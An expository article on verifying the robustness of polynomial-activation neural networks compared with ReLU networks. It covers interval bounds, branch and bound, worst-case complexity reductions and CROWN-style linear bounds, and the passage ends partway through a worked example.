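# Verifying polynomial-activation networks compared with ReLU networks

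## The verification problem and the two kinds of network

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a network's output has a stated property for every input in a region. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves things about programs. We can't prove that an image classifier recognises dogs, because nobody can write down a formula for which pictures show a dog, but many other properties do have formulas. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives several examples: a lending model should ignore an applicant's gender, a compressed network should agree with the large one it replaces, and a classifier should keep its answer when the input changes slightly. The last property, called robustness, has become the standard test case.

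Most verifiers are designed for ReLU networks, which compute functions made of flat pieces. Polynomial networks instead compute a polynomial of the input. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* that the ReLU tools exploit the flat pieces and may not extend easily to other nonlinearities. But mathematicians know a great deal about polynomials, so one might hope that polynomial networks would be easier to certify than ReLU networks.

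### Robustness as a minimization problem

A classifier f takes an input z, such as the pixel values of an image, computes one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input z₀ with correct class t and a perturbation budget ε, the inputs that differ from z₀ by at most ε in every coordinate form a box around z₀. For images, each pixel must also stay between 0 and 1.

For a rival class γ, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival:

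g(z) = f(z)ₜ − f(z)ᵧ

The verifier minimizes g over the box. If the minimum is positive, t scores higher than γ on every input in the box. A positive minimum for every rival class (nine classes for the ten handwritten digits) proves that the network is robust at z₀. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use this formulation. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) minimizes the same margin over a ball instead, so the budget limits the Euclidean distance from z₀.

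Finding the exact minimum of g can be very hard (for ReLU networks the verification question is NP-complete), but a positive lower bound is enough for a proof. If a quick calculation shows that g is at least 0.3 everywhere in the box, the proof is complete. If it shows only that g is at least −0.3, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum could still be positive and the bound too loose to show it.

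A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, so any method that computes true lower bounds on the margin is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample in every instance. Papers often use "complete" to mean both sound and complete. Methods that only search for adversarial examples can disprove robustness but cannot prove it, since a search can fail even when an adversarial example exists.

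### Intervals and splitting

The cheapest way to get a lower bound is interval bound propagation. It starts from the box, where each input has a known lower and upper limit, and carries a pair of limits for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. It needs only a few rules:

- For a weighted sum, the lower limit takes the lower limit of every term with a positive weight and the upper limit of every term with a negative weight. The upper limit does the reverse.
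- For a product of two quantities, one multiplies the endpoints in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and the largest result.
- For max(0, t) with t between l and u, the result lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u).

At the end, the lower limit for the correct class minus the upper limit for the rival is a lower bound on the margin. The whole calculation takes one pass through the network.

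The bound is often loose, though, because interval arithmetic ignores how neurons' values depend on each other. For example, if z lies in [0, 1], then z − z is zero, but interval subtraction treats the two copies of z as unrelated and returns [−1, 1]. These errors accumulate across layers.

When the bound on the whole box is inconclusive, the verifier usually turns to branch and bound, cutting the box in two and bounding each half separately. Smaller boxes have narrower intervals, so the bounds improve. The verifier discards any piece whose margin is provably positive and cuts the remaining pieces again. Meanwhile, it runs an ordinary search for an input with a negative margin and stops if it finds such a counterexample. As long as the bounds become exact when the boxes shrink, this procedure eventually settles every instance except those where the minimum is exactly zero.

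Splitting the input region into boxes can take a long time. A 784-pixel image has 784 coordinates to cut, and halving each one once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. A practical verifier therefore needs tight bounds on large boxes.

### ReLU networks

A layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies an activation function to each coordinate of the result. Without the activation function, the layers would together compute a single linear map. A ReLU network uses the activation function max(0, t), but it can also include linear layers, typically at the output.

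Each ReLU is either on, and passes t through unchanged, or off, and outputs zero. Once you fix which ones are on, the whole network is linear (plus a constant). The network as a whole is therefore piecewise linear: it divides the input space into regions, one for each on/off pattern that actually occurs, and computes a different linear function on each. Bollig has a tiny example with three ReLUs that computes the larger of two numbers:

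max(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂)

Each linear piece of a ReLU network is trivial for a verifier to handle, but the number of pieces is a problem because n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ activation patterns.

### Three forms of polynomial network

The simplest polynomial network keeps the layers and swaps the activation function for a power, tᵈ. Alexandr and colleagues work with this form. In one of their examples, two hidden neurons compute (x₁ + 2x₂)² and (3x₁ + x₂ + 1)², and two outputs mix them with different weights. Multiply everything out, and the margin between the two classes is

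−8x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + 3x₂² − 6x₁ − 2x₂

The decision boundary, where the margin is zero, is a hyperbola.

A second form has no activation functions at all and gets its nonlinearity from multiplication. *Π-nets* (2020) introduced a family of such networks, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues verify the following version. Starting from x⁽¹⁾ = W⁽¹⁾ᵀz, each step computes

x⁽ⁿ⁾ = (W⁽ⁿ⁾ᵀz) * x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾ + x⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

where the star means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and z is the original input, which enters afresh at every step. After N steps, a last linear layer turns x⁽ᴺ⁾ into scores. The recursion looks more mysterious than it is. Pull out the common factor and each step multiplies the previous vector by W⁽ⁿ⁾ᵀz + 1, so every entry of x⁽ᴺ⁾ is a product of N linear expressions in the input (with constants), and every score is a weighted sum of such products.

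In the third form, each activation is a polynomial c₀ + c₁t + … + c_d tᵈ whose coefficients are learned in training. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Nie and Tang, 2025) fixes the weights and fits only these coefficients. *DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) trains networks whose activations are polynomials in Bernstein form. The coefficients in this form bound the polynomial's values on a given interval.

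### Why people build them

The most practical reason to use polynomial activations is encryption. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, but it supports only additions and multiplications, as Li, Wu and Miao (2026) explain in *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference*. These operations cannot compute a ReLU exactly, so engineers replace it with a polynomial, preferably of low degree because each extra multiplication takes a lot of computation. In their tests, a quadratic replacement ran the activation step about four times faster than a standard higher-degree approximation. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) pursues the same goal by learning the activation functions from data.

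A robustness proof for the original ReLU network does not automatically apply to its encrypted polynomial replacement. Li and colleagues guarantee, at best, that the two networks make the same decisions on a fixed list of calibration inputs. A guarantee over a whole box of inputs requires verifying the polynomial network directly.

Some researchers like polynomials because they are easier to decompose. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) takes layers that multiply two linear maps together and breaks them into meaningful components using only the weights. On efficiency, *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (Albool, Gamal El-Din and colleagues, 2026) reports that a polynomial network with 2,226 parameters outperformed a ReLU network with 9.8 million on a particle-physics task, though I would not read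 too much into that ratio.

The comparison uses the smallest polynomial network that beats a given ReLU network, but does not include a search for the smallest ReLU network that would do equally well. Albool and colleagues also note that high-degree polynomial activations tend to make gradients explode during training, a problem they avoid by using the Bernstein form.

Khedr and Shoukry had verification in mind from the start. They chose their activations to make certification easier than it is with ReLUs.

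### What a closed form buys, and what it costs

In all three forms, each score has a closed form, a single polynomial that holds for every input, without the regions and on/off patterns of a ReLU network. The derivatives are also polynomials, so a verifier can bound how sharply the function curves. When the polynomial is written out in full, terms from different neurons can cancel, which removes slack that layer-by-layer intervals would leave in the bounds.

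The first difficulty is the degree, because composing polynomials multiplies their degrees. Alexandr and colleagues get degree dˢ for a network with activation tᵈ and s hidden layers, so ten layers of squaring produce a polynomial of degree 1,024. The product recursion adds only one to the degree at each step, because each step multiplies by one more linear expression. But designers also stack blocks of this kind, feeding the output of one into the next, and then the degrees multiply again. *Hadamard product in deep learning*, a survey by Chrysos, Wu and colleagues (2025), gives the example of N stacked blocks of degree 2, which reach degree 2ᴺ.

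Then there is the number of coefficients. A polynomial in n variables of degree D has up to

(n + D choose D)

of them, counting the constant. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) meets the same binomial as the size of a matrix in a standard method for optimizing polynomials, and notes that for fixed degree it grows like nᴰ/D!. For a 28-by-28 image, which has 784 inputs, and degree 4, the count is 15,943,435,565 coefficients per score.

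A product-based network of degree 4 with 784 inputs, 25 hidden units and ten classes has 78,660 parameters. Writing out its ten polynomials in full could take about 159 billion coefficients, roughly two million times as many. The network is a very compressed description of these polynomials, and expanding them loses that compression.

At degree 2 the expansion is still feasible for small images: 784 inputs need 308,505 coefficients per score. Abad Rocamora and colleagues expanded degree-2 networks to use them with Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, but the approach ran out of memory on 96-by-96 color images, which have 27,648 inputs. So verifiers rarely expand the polynomial. They work with the layers or the factors instead, which loses some of the cancellation that made the closed form attractive.

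### A two-input example

A network small enough to check by hand makes the trade-off concrete. Let both inputs range over [−1, 1], and define

t₁ = x₁ + x₂ and t₂ = x₁ − x₂

Both t₁ and t₂ range over [−2, 2], and the polynomial network outputs t₁² + t₂². Layerwise intervals put each square between 0 and 4, so they bound the output by 8. The true maximum is 4 because t₁ and t₂ can't both be large. For example, t₁ = 2 requires x₁ = x₂ = 1, which makes t₂ = 0.

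Expanding the squares makes the cross terms 2x₁x₂ and −2x₁x₂ cancel, leaving 2x₁² + 2x₂². Both x₁² and x₂² lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic on this formula gives a maximum of exactly 4.

Expansion doesn't always help, even here. If the output were t₂² alone, layerwise intervals would give the exact range, [0, 4]. The expanded form, x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂², would give [−2, 4] because the cross term no longer cancels.

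The ReLU version replaces the squares with absolute values and outputs |t₁| + |t₂|. Since |t| = max(0, t) + max(0, −t), this takes four ReLUs. The output equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so its true maximum is 2. Plain interval arithmetic bounds each ReLU between 0 and 2, which bounds the output by 8, four times the true maximum. Half of that bound comes from ignoring that max(0, t) and max(0, −t) are never both positive, so a verifier that treats |t| as a single operation gets a bound of 4.

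Suppose we want to prove that the polynomial network's output stays below 6. The layerwise bound of 8 is inconclusive, so branch and bound cuts both inputs at zero, which makes four boxes. On the box where both inputs lie in [0, 1], t₁ lies in [0, 2] and t₂ in [−1, 1], so the bound is 4 + 1 = 5. By symmetry, the other three boxes have the same bound, which completes the proof. The table shows the upper bounds as the cutting continues.

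| Network and method | True maximum | Whole box | 4 equal boxes | 16 equal boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁² + t₂², layerwise intervals | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4.25 |
| 2x₁² + 2x₂², intervals on the expanded form | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| \|t₁\| + \|t₂\|, four separate ReLUs | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| \|t₁\| + \|t₂\|, each \|t\| as one operation | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |

Splitting a box into smaller ones tightens the layerwise bound faster for the squares than for the four ReLUs. On a corner box with sides of length s ≤ 1, the bound exceeds the true maximum by s² for the squares and by 2s for the ReLUs.

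But with a ReLU network, it is better to split the box where the ReLUs switch on or off. The signs of t₁ and t₂ change along the two diagonals of the box, which divide it into four triangles. On each triangle, every ReLU is either always on or always off, so the output is 2x₁, −2x₁, 2x₂ or −2x₂. A linear function reaches its maximum over a triangle at a corner, so four easy calculations give the exact answer, 2.

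## How hard verification is in the worst case

Worst-case complexity measures how the time needed to solve the hardest instance of each size grows with that size. A verification instance consists of a network with rational weights, an input region and a property of the output. Its size is the number of bits needed to write down all three.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for any NP-complete problem.

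For ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in the region violates the property (the reachability problem). Verification is the same question with "yes" and "no" swapped, so it is coNP-complete (coNP is the class of problems where every "no" has a short certificate). An algorithm for one question answers the other, and many papers ignore the difference. But it matters for proofs, because a network that isn't robust always has a short refutation, while researchers don't expect every robust network to have a short proof of robustness.

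### Why the ReLU problem is in NP

Katz and colleagues announced the NP-completeness theorem in 2017, in the paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier. To argue that the problem is in NP, they used the counterexample itself as the certificate, which can be checked by running it through the network and looking at the output. A certificate has to be short, but the coordinates of a counterexample are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues gave no bound on how many digits they need.

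Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed the gap and closed it by choosing a different certificate, namely the on/off pattern of the ReLUs. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU with weighted sum s and output y contributes only linear conditions:

- if it is on, s ≥ 0 and y = s
- if it is off, s ≤ 0 and y = 0

These conditions, together with the inequalities for the input region and the violated property, form a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Any solution is a counterexample. If a counterexample exists, the linear program for its on/off pattern has a solution.

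The missing bound then follows, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution with polynomially many digits. The certificate of Katz and colleagues therefore works after all. The extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), explains this and covers every piecewise linear activation, where the certificate lists which piece each neuron is on.

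The same argument gives an algorithm for networks with few ReLUs. Ten ReLUs have 1,024 patterns, so there are 1,024 linear programs to solve, no matter how many inputs or linear neurons the network has. Complete verifiers that split on ReLUs also search through these patterns, but are designed to discard most of them early.

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, applies the argument to robustness and shows that the problem is in coNP when the budget limits the largest change to a coordinate or the sum of the changes. The proof fails for a Euclidean ball, which cannot be described by a finite set of linear inequalities, and Wurm suspects that complexity jumps sharply there. This looks too pessimistic for ReLU classifiers. Once the activation pattern is fixed, minimizing the squared distance from z₀ subject to the linear conditions is a convex quadratic program, which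 can also be solved in polynomial time, and the minimum can then be compared with ε².

### From a logic puzzle to a network

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, you take a problem already known to be NP-hard and translate its instances. Here the starting point is 3SAT. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses, each of which joins three true/false variables (or their negations) with "or", and the question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

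(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Each variable becomes a network input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, which complexity theorists call gadgets, then imitate the logic:

- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(a, b, c) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)
- and = the sum of the clause outputs

The "or" gadget outputs 0 when all three inputs are 0, and 1 when at least one is 1. So the final sum equals 3 exactly when all three clauses are true. Setting X₁ and X₂ to true and the others to false gives a sum of 3. If only X₁ is true, the third clause is false and the sum is 2.

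This would finish the proof if inputs could only be 0 or 1, but they can also take any value in between. If every input is ½, each negation is also ½, each clause adds up to 1.5, and every "or" gadget outputs 1. The network's output would then indicate that every formula has a solution, including the contradictory ones.

Katz and colleagues tried to block fractional inputs with one more gadget per variable,

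z = max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1)

for a tiny ε, and required z to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only inputs near 0 or 1 could pass this test. But at x = 2ε both terms vanish, so z = 0 and the input passes. In fact every x between 0 and 1 passes, including ½, so the gadget blocks nothing.

Sälzer and Lange replace it with

z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

This equals |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Requiring z = 0 for each variable repairs the reduction.

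Nobody, including Sälzer and Lange, had doubted the theorem itself. Katz and colleagues fixed the gadget differently in a later version of their paper, but according to Sälzer and Lange that version still lacks the bound on the digits. A second proof, by Ruan and colleagues, had a similar flaw. It used the sign of a number as its truth value, but the sign of a sum depends on the sizes of its terms as well as their signs. For example, 2 − 3 is negative, while 2 − 1 is positive.

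### How simple a hard network can be

Researchers have tried quite a few restrictions on these networks, and verification remains hard under most of them. This suggests that the hardness doesn't come from some unusual feature that a mild restriction would remove.

One hidden layer and one output are enough. For n variables, Sälzer and Lange use the network

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − (the sum of the three entries of clause j))

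on the box where every input lies between 0 and 1. The first sum is at most n/2, and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts something unless every clause is true. So y reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. The formula above, with four variables and three clauses, needs eleven ReLUs.

This construction can be read directly as a robustness question in which the correct class has the constant score n/2, the rival class has the score y, and every coordinate of the starting input is ½. The margin is positive at that input, and it stays positive on the whole box exactly when the formula has no solution.

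Sälzer and Lange also restrict the connections and the weights. The problem stays NP-hard if each ReLU takes input from only one neuron and all other neurons are linear. It also stays NP-hard if every weight and bias must be zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number, whatever those two numbers are.

In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) study two-layer networks, which they define as one hidden ReLU layer followed by a linear output. They first consider networks without biases, for which it is NP-complete to decide whether the output is positive anywhere in the input space.

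Such a network has a useful scaling property: doubling the input doubles the output. If the output is positive somewhere, it is therefore also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding biases moves this picture to any other center, so verification is coNP-hard on every region with an interior, including a ball of any radius. A smaller perturbation budget doesn't help in the worst case. (Froese, Grillo and Skutella describe one hidden layer with a single output as an open case. Sälzer and Lange had settled it for a box, so the new part is that the shape of the region hardly matters and that the hard core needs no biases.)

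A shallow ReLU network is easier to verify when it has few inputs. With one hidden layer of n neurons and d inputs, it has at most about nᵈ linear pieces, so for two or three inputs a verifier can check them all. The exponent grows with depth. For ℓ layers, counting the linear output as one, checking every piece takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is essentially the best possible running time under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that every algorithm for 3SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

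The 3SAT construction doesn't cover deep networks with very few neurons per layer, because it uses neurons for every variable and so gets wider as the formula grows. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) encode the same problem in networks of width 4 with a single input between 0 and 1.

The construction encodes the whole assignment as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, (true, false) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Binary digits would not work because reading the first one requires a jump from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and ReLU networks are continuous. With the digits 1 and 3, every encoded number is either below ½ or at least ¾, so the network's output can rise continuously from one value to the other between ½ and ¾. The network can then read the digits one at a time and check the clauses along the way.

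But most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes. The fractal gadget of the title is a subnetwork of width 2. Applied n times, it outputs zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes. One more neuron per layer carries this error signal to the end, which brings the width to 4. At width 1 the problem is easy because the network computes a monotone function with few pieces. The problem remains open for widths 2 and 3.

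A companion paper reaches width 4 by another route. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, build a width-4 ReLU network that simulates one step of a Turing machine each time it runs, and then feed its output back in as the next input. They ask whether some starting point ever reaches a target region:

- With a step limit T written as T tally marks, the problem is NP-complete. The unrolled system is then an ordinary deep network of width 4.
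- If T is an ordinary binary number, so that a short instance can demand exponentially many steps, the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time version of NP.
- With no limit, the problem is undecidable.

Bournez and colleagues conclude that the cost of certification grows with depth rather than with width.

Verification is still hard in the worst case even when approximate answers are enough. Bournez and colleagues show that approximating the smallest output to within a certain constant is NP-hard, which they derive from a similar result about 3SAT.

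### Squares on a box: maximum cut

Polynomial networks don't escape. A cut of a graph divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges that run between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of size at least k is one of the classic NP-complete problems, and it turns into a polynomial network almost without effort. Give each vertex i an input xᵢ between −1 and 1, and let

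p(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / 4

where the sum runs over the edges. This is a network with one hidden layer, one square neuron per edge, and output weights of ¼.

At a corner of the box every input is −1 or 1, which puts each vertex in one of two groups. An edge between the groups contributes 2²/4 = 1 and an edge inside a group contributes 0, so p equals the size of the cut.

p reaches its maximum over the box at a corner. If you hold all inputs but one fixed, p is either constant or an upward-opening parabola in the remaining input, so it is highest at an end of the interval. You can therefore move the inputs to −1 or 1 one at a time without lowering p. So the maximum over the box is the size of the maximum cut.

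This becomes a robustness question if the correct class has the constant score k − ½, the rival class has the score p(x), and the unperturbed input is the origin, where p is zero. If each coordinate can change by at most 1, the network is robust exactly when no cut has k or more edges. Verifying polynomial networks on a box is therefore coNP-hard, even with one hidden layer of degree 2 and positive output weights.

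The product-based networks are no easier to verify. For t = xᵢ − xⱼ, one hidden unit of the degree-2 recursion can compute t(t + 1) and another −t(−t + 1). Their sum is 2t², so two units per edge with output weights of ⅛ reproduce p exactly.

Replacing each square with an absolute value gives the ReLU counterpart

q(x) = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / 2

with two ReLUs per edge. It agrees with p at every corner, and it is also convex, so it has the same maximum. Between the corners q is never smaller than p, because t²/4 ≤ |t|/2 whenever t lies between −2 and 2.

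In a triangle, for example, the cut has size 0 if all three vertices are in one group. Any other division separates one vertex from the other two and cuts two edges, so the maximum cut has size 2.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | p, with squares | q, with ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Intervals bound each edge's term by 1, which gives an upper bound of 3 for both networks. This corresponds to cutting all three edges of the triangle, which is impossible.

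### Squares on a ball: an eigenvalue

Shallow networks of both kinds are therefore NP-hard to verify on a box, but they differ in difficulty on a ball. The difference appears when checking whether a network with one hidden layer, no biases, and output weights of either sign has a positive output anywhere in a ball around the origin.

With squares, the network computes

f(x) = Σ aₖ (wₖ · x)² = xᵀMx

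where M is the matrix Σ aₖ wₖ wₖᵀ. On a ball of radius r, the maximum of f is r² times the largest eigenvalue of M (or zero, if no eigenvalue is positive). The answer is yes exactly when M has a positive eigenvalue, which a computer can check in polynomial time even for thousands of inputs. With biases the formula gains linear terms, but optimizing a single quadratic over a ball still takes only polynomial time.

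With ReLUs, this is the question that Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved NP-complete. Their proof uses the same network as the maximum-cut example, except that each edge now has a weight that can be negative:

φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

They ask whether some cut has positive total weight, which they also prove is NP-complete. When the order of the inputs by size is fixed, φ is linear, and its value is a sum of the weights of a few cuts with nonnegative coefficients. At x = (3, 1, 0), for example, φ equals 2w₁₂ + 3w₁₃ + w₂₃, which is twice the weight of the cut that separates vertex 1 from the others, plus the weight of the cut that separates vertex 3. So φ can be positive only if some cut has positive weight.

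Although the two problems are similar, the eigenvalue doesn't determine whether any cut has positive weight. For example, if the edges 12, 23 and 13 of a triangle have weights −3, −3 and 2, the three cuts have weights −1, −1 and −6. None is positive, so the ReLU network is never positive. But the network with squares gives −3 − 3 + 2 · 4 = 2 at the input (1, 0, −1). This input puts vertex 2 halfway between vertices 1 and 3, while a cut must put each vertex in one of two groups. The total is positive because squaring doubles the long difference and leaves the two short ones unchanged. Computing the eigenvalue is therefore a different problem from finding a positive cut, and an easier one.

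The eigenvalue bound can still be useful for a box. The box for the unweighted triangle fits inside a ball of radius √3, and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix for p is ¾, so p is at most 3 · ¾ = 2.25 on the whole box. The true maximum is 2. The interval bound of 3 is too loose to prove that the output stays below 2.5, but the eigenvalue bound proves it without any splitting. In higher dimensions the ball extends much further beyond the faces of the box, and the bound can become very loose.

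Nor does the advantage on balls last beyond one layer of squares. Two layers can compute

Σ 2xᵢ²xⱼ²

over the edges of a graph, since 2xᵢ²xⱼ² = (xᵢ² + xⱼ²)² − (xᵢ²)² − (xⱼ²)². By a theorem that Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965, the maximum of this sum on the unit ball is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of vertices that are all joined to each other. For the triangle that gives ⅔. Finding ω is NP-hard, so verifying networks with two layers of squares is NP-hard on balls as well.

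### Deep polynomial networks

For ReLU networks, fixing which units are on or off reduces verification to linear programming. A polynomial network has no such on/off pattern to guess, so the obvious alternative is to guess the counterexample itself, as Katz and colleagues did for ReLU networks. Their argument omits a bound on the number of digits in the counterexample, and for polynomial networks that bound does not follow automatically.

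Polynomial-activation networks are hard to verify in the worst case partly because they can square a number repeatedly. If a network with 30 neurons squares its input 30 times, an input of 2 gives an output with more than a billion binary digits. Evaluating such a network exactly therefore takes time exponential in its size. Repeated squaring can also produce very small numbers, so the only counterexamples may need an exponential number of digits to write down.

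Solutions can also be irrational. Suppose a network with square neurons computes the product

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

and the question is whether some input with x + y = 3 gives the output 1. It does, but only at x = (3 ± √5)/2. Nobody can write that number down in full, although one can describe it as a root of x² − 3x + 1. In a system with many variables such descriptions can become exponentially long too.

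The formula for xy lets a network multiply using squares and weighted sums, so it can encode any system of polynomial equations. Deciding whether such a system has a real solution defines the complexity class ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals). In *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2023) proves that reachability is ∃ℝ-complete for every non-linear polynomial activation, whereas it is NP-complete for activations that are piecewise linear but not linear. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of ∃ℝ problems, now includes an entry for this problem.

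The class ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger, though nobody has proved it. Canny showed in 1988 that a computer can solve every problem in ∃ℝ with a polynomial amount of memory, so a complete verifier for polynomial networks exists in principle. Nobody knows whether one exists for networks that use the exponential function exactly.

Wurm's theorem allows several conditions on the output, while a robustness query has a single margin. For one layer of squares and one margin, the question stays in NP, by a theorem of Vavasis (1990) on quadratic programs. With two layers, it becomes ∃ℝ-hard even for one margin, because the network can encode a system of equations. The first layer computes the error in each equation, and the second squares the errors and adds them up. The output is never negative, and it is zero exactly where all the equations hold. Some versions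 of the equation problem remain ∃ℝ-complete when every variable is confined to a fixed interval, so restricting the inputs to a box doesn't remove the hardness.

### Trained networks

Deep polynomial networks are probably harder to certify than ReLU networks when the answer must be exact, because ∃ℝ is probably larger than NP. Suppose, however, that each layer keeps its values between −1 and 1, and that the verifier may give either answer when the margin is within a small tolerance of zero. Thirty squarings then magnify a small input error by at most 2³⁰, about a billion, so about thirty extra binary digits are enough to compensate. Rounded counterexamples are therefore short, which puts this version of the problem in NP.

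Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove that verification with this kind of tolerance is NP-complete at width 6 for smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid. Their theorem excludes polynomials, so it does not show how narrow a polynomial network must be for this version of the problem to become easy.

Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet the conditions for NP-hardness. This is true in the sense that a network with one hidden layer and ordinary weights belongs to a class that contains hard instances. But the network itself need not be a hard instance, since training is not designed to encode a logic puzzle in the weights.

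Some of the hard instances could not run on ordinary hardware. In the width-4 construction, two assignments of 30 variables can correspond to inputs that differ by 2⁻⁵⁹, a difference too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to detect in that range. The layers that check the clauses have to magnify tiny differences by a factor exponential in the number of variables times the number of clauses. A trained network that did anything similar would have no robustness to certify.

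Real instances can also have structure that the worst case lacks. On a small box around an image, interval bounds may show that most ReLUs are always on or always off. If only ten remain undecided, solving the 1,024 linear programs from earlier is enough to decide the question, even if the network has a million neurons. For polynomial networks, Alexandr and colleagues propose an architecture-dependent measure based on the number of critical points of the distance to the decision boundary.

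A complexity class describes how the computation required grows over an infinite family of instances, so we can't use it to predict how long one particular network will take to verify. A verifier might need a second for one network and a century for another of the same size, depending mostly on how tight its bounds are on the boxes it processes.

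## Branch and bound with straight-line bounds

The leading verifiers for ReLU networks get tighter bounds than interval arithmetic by enclosing each nonlinearity between straight lines. The lines combine into one linear function of the input that stays below the margin on the whole box, and whose minimum there is easy to compute. If that minimum is negative, the verifier splits the problem in two and repeats the procedure on each part. The same procedure works for polynomial networks, since a square also fits between two lines and a product between planes, but splitting doesn't make a square exactly linear as it does a ReLU.

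### Putting a triangle around a ReLU

Suppose a quick calculation shows that the input t of a ReLU lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always on, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off. Either way it is linear and needs no approximation. It is undecided if l < 0 < u. Its output y = max(0, t) then satisfies three linear inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ t
- y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality uses the secant, the straight line through the two ends of the graph. Together the inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. If t lies between −1 and 1, for example, the triangle allows any output from 0 to ½ at t = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. In general the gap at t = 0 is −lu/(u − l), and the gap shrinks to zero at both ends of the interval.

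In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) trace the triangle to Planet, a verifier Ehlers published in 2017. Reluplex had used the cruder upper bound y ≤ u.

If you replace every undecided ReLU with its triangle, minimizing the margin becomes a linear program. The triangles contain every possible input-output pair of the ReLUs and some extra points, so the optimum is a lower bound on the true minimum margin. Early verifiers called a linear programming solver for every piece of the search, which is slow for large networks. These solvers also make poor use of graphics processors (GPUs), which get their speed from doing many simple calculations at once.

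### Carrying the lines back to the input

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that needs no solver. It keeps the secant as the upper line but uses only one lower line, y ≥ αt, with a slope α between 0 and 1. It then works backward from the output.

Say the verifier already knows that

margin ≥ Σ Aⱼyⱼ + c

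where the yⱼ are the outputs of some layer. Each yⱼ lies between a lower line pⱼtⱼ + qⱼ and an upper line rⱼtⱼ + sⱼ in the neuron's input tⱼ. To keep the inequality true, the verifier substitutes the lower line where Aⱼ is positive and the upper line where Aⱼ is negative. The result is

margin ≥ Σ A′ⱼtⱼ + c′

with

- A′ⱼ = Aⱼpⱼ if Aⱼ ≥ 0, and Aⱼrⱼ if Aⱼ < 0
- c′ = c + the sum of Aⱼqⱼ over the nonnegative Aⱼ + the sum of Aⱼsⱼ over the negative ones

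Each tⱼ is a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before (plus a constant), so the verifier can put that sum in its place without any error and repeat the step. Eventually it reaches the input z and has margin ≥ A·z + c. On the box with budget ε around z₀, the right-hand side is never smaller than

A·z₀ − ε Σ|Aᵢ| + c

The same calculation gives the limits l and u for each hidden neuron by treating that neuron as the output. In 2018 CROWN could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

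Bunel and colleagues have an example that is small enough to do by hand. Two inputs range over [−2, 2], and with s = x₁ + x₂ the output is

y = −max(0, s) − max(0, −s)

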